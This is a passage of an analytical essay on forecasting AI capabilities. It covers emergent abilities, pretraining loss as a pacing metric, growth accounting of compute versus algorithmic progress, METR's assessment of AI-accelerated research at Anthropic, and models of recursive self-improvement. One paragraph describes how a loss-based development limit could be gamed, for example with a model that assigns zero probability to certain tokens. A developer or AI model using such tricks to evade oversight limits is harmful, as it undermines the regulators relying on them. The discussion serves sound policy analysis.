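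Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this accounts for many of the jumps. In their model, the loss per token, L, falls as a power law with scale. The probability of a correct token is then e^−L, and the probability of getting all K tokens of an answer right is about e^−KL, which stays near zero over a wide range of scales and then climbs. They checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. The ability appeared abruptly when they counted only fully correct answers, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. On a larger set of questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that had supplied many of the examples, they found that over 92 per cent of the reported emergent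 abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks just by choosing strict ways of scoring.

So a jump in a score need not reflect a jump inside the model, though it may still matter a great deal in practice. A proof with a false step doesn't prove anything and a program that crashes is of little use, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for many kinds of work. The critique helps a forecaster only if there is a smoother measure to track and a known way to convert it into the score that counts. In the example, the forecaster would need to know the number of steps and whether mistakes are independent. If a model makes a mistake on one step in ten but notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 0.95 per step, and it finishes 36 per cent of the 20-step tasks instead of 12 per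 cent.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same text and found that models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores on MMLU and on school mathematics problems stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved as loss fell further, even when the team used smooth measures. This is good evidence that an ability can have a loss threshold. But a threshold applies only when the training text, the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the architecture stay the same, and the team found the thresholds after training the models.

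### Predicting a score before training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes two forecasts made in advance. The developers accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. For this they forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. When they sorted the problems by difficulty, the forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

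The same report describes a test on which extrapolation would have failed. Models had to judge whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, apparently because larger models judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

Many later forecasts of test scores have two steps. Researchers first use small models to fit a curve that predicts the loss on a test's correct answers from compute, or from parameters and data. They then relate that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat at chance, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports such a forecast for a set of school science questions. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest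 model's score.

Other forecasts were less successful. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small models with 1 per cent of the compute used for two larger models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then used the small models to predict the larger models' accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tests, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points, about the same as the difference between Gopher's and Chinchilla's scores on MMLU.

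Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 0.25 to 0.30, it gets the question right when the most likely wrong option is at 0.28 and wrong when that option is at 0.35. Loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. In a 2024 follow-up to the *Mirage* paper, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that each step in turning probabilities into an accuracy score weakens the relationship with compute, and that a good forecast must therefore also predict how probability shifts among the wrong options.

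Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied scaling without training new models. They collected benchmark scores for about a hundred public models and found that three underlying quantities explained about 97 per cent of the variation. Within each family of models, these quantities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, although some families gain more from the same compute than others. The team then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these quantities to performance on harder tasks, and used results from weaker models to predict those of stronger ones. They could predict several abilities that Wei and colleagues had described as emergent, as well as GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a program that carries out a task over many actions.

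The researchers behind these results chose which tests to study. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data from a wide range of tests to see how often such relationships hold, and found a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a trend. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, could also change the trend completely. The models were small by commercial standards, and some of the noisy tests might show clearer trends with larger models. Still, a forecaster who picks a test at random should not expect a smooth curve.

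All of these methods also need an existing test on which some current models score above chance. They can estimate when a model will pass a known exam, but they don't help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. Many of the most ambitious claims about scale concern such abilities.

### The companies' loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could test the relationship between loss and ability only on public models, because the leading companies did not publish their loss figures. On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that plots the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He argues that developers should agree on limits to development based partly on loss, and released the figures as a first step.

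The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, tested on a fixed, held-out portion of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki gives log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats per token. The table also includes a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, calculated from OpenAI's numbers as e^(−loss).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
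|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive use of written-out reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematical problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | further abilities, not specified |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives an average stretch of 20 tokens about 20 times the probability that a model at 0.91 does, and a stretch of 100 tokens about 3 million times. But these are probabilities of reproducing one particular text, and a programmer usually has many acceptable ways to write the same function.

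Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. He writes that when the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving, one after another, questions that staff had long thought about. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks a similar leap in deep-learning research is conceivable as soon as 2027. He also says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

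Microsoft soon published a comparable number. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who gives a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a base model called MAI-2 Base. Suleyman puts this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokenizer. He calls this a special case and suggests bits per byte for comparisons between other companies. That measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

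Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

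Kaplan's post also mentions an unreleased model. Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that this model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. The company's best public model scores 179.4. A commenter under Lifland's post infers from the loss plot that two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, share the same pretraining. If that is right, any difference in ability between them came from post-training and would not appear in a plot of pretraining loss.

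### Did lower loss bring the new abilities?

Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after seeing both. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which ability would appear at which level. Pachocki concedes this, which limits what his figures can support. The mathematical example relies on only one model at about 0.76, so the data can't show whether the threshold is 0.76 or 0.79, or whether something else that changed in the new model produced the ability. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.7 doesn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result would confirm it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to talk of emergence applies fully here.

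Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematical results but asks how much of the correlation is due to everything improving over time. Between 2022 and 2026, companies also improved their post-training, gave models more inference compute and built better software around them, so any quantity that fell over those years would correlate with the new abilities. Comparing models from different companies would be a better test. MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol have similar loss on the same text. If loss largely determines what abilities post-training can bring out, the two should do about equally well on open mathematical problems after the same post-training. A large difference between them would be evidence against loss being the cause.

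Pachocki's account fits the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 least well. Mowshowitz reads the plot as showing almost the same loss for these two models, which are almost three years apart, and a lower loss for GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

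Over the same period, models became much more capable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of programming tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time they take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4, and its numbers imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Task length therefore rose eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while loss fell by 0.08, and then ninetyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, with almost no change in loss. The later estimates are very noisy. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly newer model from Anthropic, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even an error of that size would leave most of the increase in place.

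Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, noting that written-out reasoning greatly increases ability but does not lower perplexity. He replies that pretraining creates latent abilities and post-training draws them out, and that GPT-4's base model already reasoned well enough to make that worthwhile. If he is right, loss determines what a model could do with the right post-training, which may come years later. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving GPT-4's base model the best current post-training. But it would make loss much less useful for forecasting, because loss would not show when an ability will arrive, and a model with low loss might already have abilities that nobody has drawn out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that current base models are good enough for post-training alone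 to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Loss and ability also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed roughly constant, while Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Yet OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024 and began to fall quickly only in early 2026. If loss were the main driver of the index, OpenAI's acceleration should have come in 2026. The mismatch isn't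 conclusive, because the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions and a lower loss may take time to show up in released products.

### A test made of one company's code

The choice of test text raises separate problems. OpenAI has used its own code as test text for years, and the loss forecast in the GPT-4 report was also for internal code. This is sensible for a company that wants text outside its models' training data. But success at predicting code is only indirect evidence about chemistry or medicine, and loss on code can fall for reasons that have little to do with general ability. For example, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions in passing that some gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. More code in training should lower loss on a code test, even if the model gets no better at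 anything else. Newer models have also been trained on text about newer programming libraries, which would help them predict recent code.

OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem. It left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the plot because their training data makes loss on code a poor indicator of their general ability. The same doubt must apply to some degree to every later model whose training mixture differed from its predecessor's. It is more serious because Lourie and colleagues found that changing the test text could alter the relationship between loss and scores.

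Some of the flat stretch may come from the tokenizer. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the plot may not correct for this. Loss per token depends on how much text a token covers. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected switch could hide an improvement of about 0.05, more than half the recorded fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz also says that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but cannot rule it out, partly because there is little held-out text.

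In extreme cases, a model's loss can be unrelated to its ability. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its average loss on ordinary text is infinite. They warn that a company could use a trick like this to get around a limit based on loss, and they expect subtler versions to be harder to spot. Loss might also be misleading without any intent to deceive if a model is trained to predict several tokens at once or uses an unusual tokenizer. It can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not show that a model's answers are accurate.

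No one knows the floor for this text either. If it were 0.5, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have closed 37 per cent of the distance to it. If it were 0.65, the same step would have closed 58 per cent, and a model at 0.68 could improve by only 0.03 more. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, with each small drop bringing a larger gain in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes loss weaker evidence, because he could then interpret either a fast or a slow fall as rapid progress.

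### Dates on the axis

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of the 13 published models, fitted two straight lines to the plot. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.7 range takes about five or six months at the later rate and about three years at the earlier one. The fast stretch covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models, so the forecast depends heavily on a line fitted to few points.

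A faster fall could mean that OpenAI increased its training compute more quickly, found better methods, or moved its data closer to the test. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. That explanation combines research and compute, which have to be separated to assess the scaling hypothesis. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would be enough to explain the fall. If they lay well below it, OpenAI would have found a way to get more from the same compute.

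## How much of the progress is due to scale

AI researchers use growth accounting, a technique from economics, to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. In the 1950s Robert Solow used it to estimate how much of American economic growth came from having more machines and more labour. He weighted the growth of each input by its share of national income and subtracted the total from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year, capital by 3 per cent with a weight of 0.3, and labour by 1 per cent with a weight of 0.7. The inputs explain 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 percentage points, and the other 1.4 count as technical progress. Moses Abramovitz, another economist of the period, called this remainder a measure of our ignorance. Nobody observes it directly, and it includes any errors in measuring capital and labour as well as better machines and better management.

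In AI, the output is a model's performance and the main input is training compute. Researchers compare models from different years and estimate how much less compute the later ones needed to reach the same loss or test score. They count the whole reduction as algorithmic progress, whatever caused it.

Compute and efficiency multiply, so their logarithms add, and each can have a share of the total. For example, if compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Compute's share of the logarithmic gain is

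log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59 per cent.

### Estimates from past models

Later work often starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of published language models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 team found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. The efficiency gain averages about 2.5-fold a year. Compute accounts for 62 per cent of the combined gain, measured logarithmically, which is close to its share in the example.

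Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a simpler measure that gives almost the same rate. The training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the fall to algorithmic progress.

Developers trained later models with more compute, so researchers who fit a formula to past models can easily attribute the effect of compute to a model's date, or the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument by Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, that correcting for this may reduce the 2024 estimate by about a factor of ten. Efficiency would then have risen about 2,200-fold, and compute's share would be 68 per cent.

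### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions by running experiments that changed one method at a time. They define the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f(C). The gain can be larger for a big model than for a small one, and reporting "algorithmic progress" as a single number hides this difference.

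The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure how much performance suffers. Using a small transformer, they varied the learning algorithm, the learning-rate schedule and several details of the network, such as how it represents the position of a token. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains that individual papers report therefore overstates progress. From the literature, the team estimated that untested inventions contributed less than another factor of ten. At small scale, then, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

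They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending both trends to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, compared with the 2024 study's estimate of 60 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The refinements researchers have made to transformers since 2017, however, helped about equally at every size tested.

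A difference in slope has a large effect over a wide range of compute. If the loss above the floor falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one, the gain f(C) grows as C^(1−a/b). When the exponents are equal, the gain is constant, as early experiments by Hestness and colleagues suggested. If a is 0.8 times b, the gain grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute. Over six orders of magnitude, it grows 16-fold without any new invention.

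Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also improves efficiency more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. The waste increases with the compute budget but remains below tenfold over much of the range that developers now use. They say they don't know which developers followed Kaplan's advice or Chinchilla's.

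Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, all the gains in their account multiply to a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better division between parameters and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

This is good evidence that people with small budgets gained much less from new methods than the 2024 estimate implies. The 88 per cent is much less certain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so most of the estimated gain comes from extrapolation. If the ratio a/b in the example were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the gain over six orders of magnitude would be 32-fold instead of 16-fold. The comparison also depends on using a plain, single-layer LSTM.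 A second layer made it worse in the team's tests, but the team left out newer recurrent designs, which might have narrowed the gap. The team's total is also lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

The 700-fold fall in the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fits this account poorly. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch to transformers, the largest item in the account, cannot explain any of the fall. GPT-2 is also small by today's standards, which should have limited the gain from Chinchilla scaling. Some of the difference may come from software that uses the chips more fully, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations. Some may come from better training text or from methods introduced after 2023. Even so, small models seem to have gained more from new methods than the ablations suggest.

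### Why the division is partly a convention

In the earlier example, compute grew 5-fold and efficiency 3-fold a year. If 88 per cent of the efficiency gain exists only because developers also increased compute, one could credit that part to scale. Compute's share then rises from 59 to 95 per cent:

(1.61 + 0.88 × 1.10) / 2.71 = 95 per cent.

But that part of the gain would also disappear without the new methods. Someone who credits it to methods again gets 59 per cent for compute, and someone who divides it equally gets 77 per cent. The three differ only in how they assign a gain that needed both, and they could agree about what would have happened with less compute or with older methods.

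The order of the changes has the same effect. The table shows a hypothetical case with gains similar to those Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer. The entries are effective compute, the amount of compute the old method would need for the same result.

| Budget | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 77,000 |

If a developer adopts the new method first and then increases the budget, the method brings an 8-fold gain, or 18 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If the developer increases the budget first, the starting and end points are the same, but the method brings a 77-fold gain, or 39 per cent of the total.

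Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If that continued but nobody improved on the transformer, and a were again 0.8 times b, efficiency would still rise by about a third a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a transformer. Some of the steady algorithmic progress in the historical record may therefore be a side effect of growing compute budgets.

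A forecaster can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the example, if none of the efficiency gains depended on scale, they would all continue and progress would run at 41 per cent of its former speed. If 88 per cent of them depended on scale, progress would run at only 5 per cent. The experiments on small models are not yet strong enough to settle how much of the gains depend on scale.

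### A single scale for test scores

These estimates mostly concern pretraining loss, which misses much of what post-training adds. To measure progress by what models can do, researchers need scores they can compare over many years, but most tests become too easy within months or a few years. A model from 2026 would get nearly everything right on a test from 2019, and the tests that are useful today are so hard that a 2019 model would score near zero.

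Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this problem by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. They assume that every model has a capability m, and that every test has a difficulty d and a slope s, such that

score = σ(s × (m − d)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent. The slope is high if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A computer searches for the values of m, d and s that best reproduce the known scores.

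In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 23, 57 and 88 per cent. The scale has no natural zero, so the team set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady upward trend they found does not come from an assumption about either.

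The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale with different units. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, at 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. In the paper's original units, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues also found that capability tracks METR's measure of task length quite well. By their formula, a year's gain of 0.55 makes the tasks a model can complete about 7.6 times as long.

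A single capability score leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. The newest tests may also look harder than they are, because few models have done well enough on them to show where scores start to rise with capability. Google DeepMind paid for the work and two of its employees are among the authors, though the code is public.

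When capability is measured on a single scale, researchers can compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. One likely reason it is higher is that test scores include the effects of post-training. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025, similarly concludes that abilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because companies found ways to improve models with a fraction of their training compute. But if researchers count only training compute, they can also attribute gains from inference compute to better methods. A model that scores higher because it reasons for longer then looks more efficient, even though its users pay for the extra computation.

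### Data as a third factor

Splitting progress into compute and methods puts data partly in each category. The number of training tokens counts toward compute, since training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND). This formula doesn't measure text quality, so gains from a cleaner or better chosen corpus are counted as algorithmic progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that more and better data drove most of the gains. If he is right, neither "scale" nor "better algorithms" describes the main cause well.

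The Chinchilla formula shows why this claim is hard to test. Suppose that better text makes each token worth q tokens of the old kind, and that a more sample-efficient method, one that learns more from each example, multiplies that value by h. The data term becomes B/(qhD)^β, where D is the number of tokens. With the refitted constants, doubling q, h or D lowers this term from 0.075 to about 0.058. The loss depends only on the product of the three, so researchers cannot tell from losses alone whether the text or the method improved. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that most algorithmic progress acts like an increase in data. We would expect this if Patel were right, but also if researchers had found more sample-efficient methods.

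For pretraining loss up to 2023, Patel's claim looks too strong. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates in the literature that better data selection improved efficiency by at most a factor of three, but considered them too uncertain to include in their total. Even if they had included the full factor of three, data selection would account for only 12 per cent of the logarithmic efficiency gain. Counting the additional text that developers used would increase data's share, but that text is already counted as part of compute.

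The claim is more plausible for particular abilities. If a developer adds many worked mathematics solutions to the training data, a model may become much better at mathematics while its average loss on general text hardly changes. The different strengths of Claude and Gemini fit this explanation, although Ho and colleagues treat them only as weak evidence that companies optimise for different tasks. To test the claim properly, researchers could train the same network with the same compute on a typical 2020 corpus and a typical 2026 corpus, give both models the same post-training, and compare their scores.

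### The speed-up at Anthropic

The companies have much better data on their own compute and methods than outsiders do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal test scores, compute figures and unreleased models' results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, presents what they were allowed to share. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The METR team judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

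METR staff had good reason to expect a smaller change. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear speed-up would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though they consider this number very uncertain. Anthropic staff told them that AI mainly helps human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

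This finding concerns the acceleration, not the underlying trend. Suppose that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress was 1, with 0.59 from compute and 0.41 from methods, as in the example above. If the rate is now 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.59, compute's share has fallen to 31 per cent. AI assistance contributes 80 per cent of the additional 0.9, which is 0.72, or 38 per cent of the current rate. If one also credits compute with the efficiency gains that depend on scale, its contribution was 0.95 and is still half of the total. (These sums assume that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.)

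Even the 38 per cent depends partly on scale. Anthropic used a great deal of compute to train the models that now assist its researchers, and it uses more to run them. The company can use much more inference compute for research while its training compute grows at the same rate as before.

The cause also seems to have changed over time. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in the spring of 2026, was much more capable than its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the model might instead reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain. METR staff have seen the compute figures and Todd had not, so their conclusion carries more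 weight. But they accept that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's explanation and the 80 per cent can both be right if AI became much more useful during 2026.

The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and falls to 1.4 when METR staff include models from all developers. They suggest the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

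Anthropic's newer, unreleased models also raise METR's estimate above the speed-up of about 1.7 that the company reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The strongest evidence against that interpretation comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

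The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly on tests of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although that test's data begin only about a year before the first reasoning models. METR staff add that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. However, the index has sometimes underestimated the growth in models' practical effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

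Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR staff found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in how its progress appeared, and it decided which evidence the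 public could see. For now, the claim that training compute did not cause the speed-up depends largely on trust in METR's judgement.

### How strongly progress feeds on itself

If AI assistance speeds up AI research, better models should help researchers build the next models faster still. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, published a model of this feedback in September 2026. It uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

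s + u × v > 1.

Here s is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate at which researchers find further improvements. It is usually well below 1 in other industries, because the easier discoveries come first. The effect of AI capability on that rate is u, and the effect of efficiency on capability is v. If s is 0.5, u is 2 and v is 0.2, the sum is 0.9, and without more researchers or compute the growth of efficiency gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and u rises to 3, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up without any additional inputs. (These values are only illustrations.)

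From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research can sustain an acceleration by itself if a one-point rise on the ECI makes the research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them puts the gain at about 9 per cent a point since the introduction of coding agents. The ECI rose at a rate of 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. At that pace, if the gains compound, research would be about 4 times as productive after a year at 9 per cent a point, and about 9 times as productive at 15 per cent. The feedback therefore appears too weak, but Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

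The engineers' reports are weak evidence for this estimate. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR staff gave these answers little weight, partly because faster individuals do not necessarily make the whole company faster. If the answers were accurate, individual productivity rose 12-fold while the speed of progress only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues discuss bottlenecks that could explain this gap, including a shortage of compute for experiments and parts of research that still require human judgement.

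METR's finding does not show that the acceleration has become self-sustaining. Progress can double in speed while s + u × v is below 1 if other inputs keep growing, as Anthropic's training compute did. The condition describes what would happen if compute were held fixed. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most efficiency gains depend on scale, estimates from years when compute grew rapidly will overstate how strong the feedback would be if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues likewise see the past dependence of algorithmic progress on growing compute as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

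## Reasoning models and the dispute over whether scale is enough

The reasoning models behind much of OpenAI's progress before 2026 score higher with more compute, as the scaling hypothesis would suggest. But companies use that compute to train the models and generate answers in a way that the 2020 hypothesis did not include, so its defenders and critics both cite these models as evidence.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

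The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full public account of the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. They chose questions in mathematics, programming and logic, because a program can check the final answers. Each training step for the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went as follows:

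1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first and its final answer last. The 16 answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
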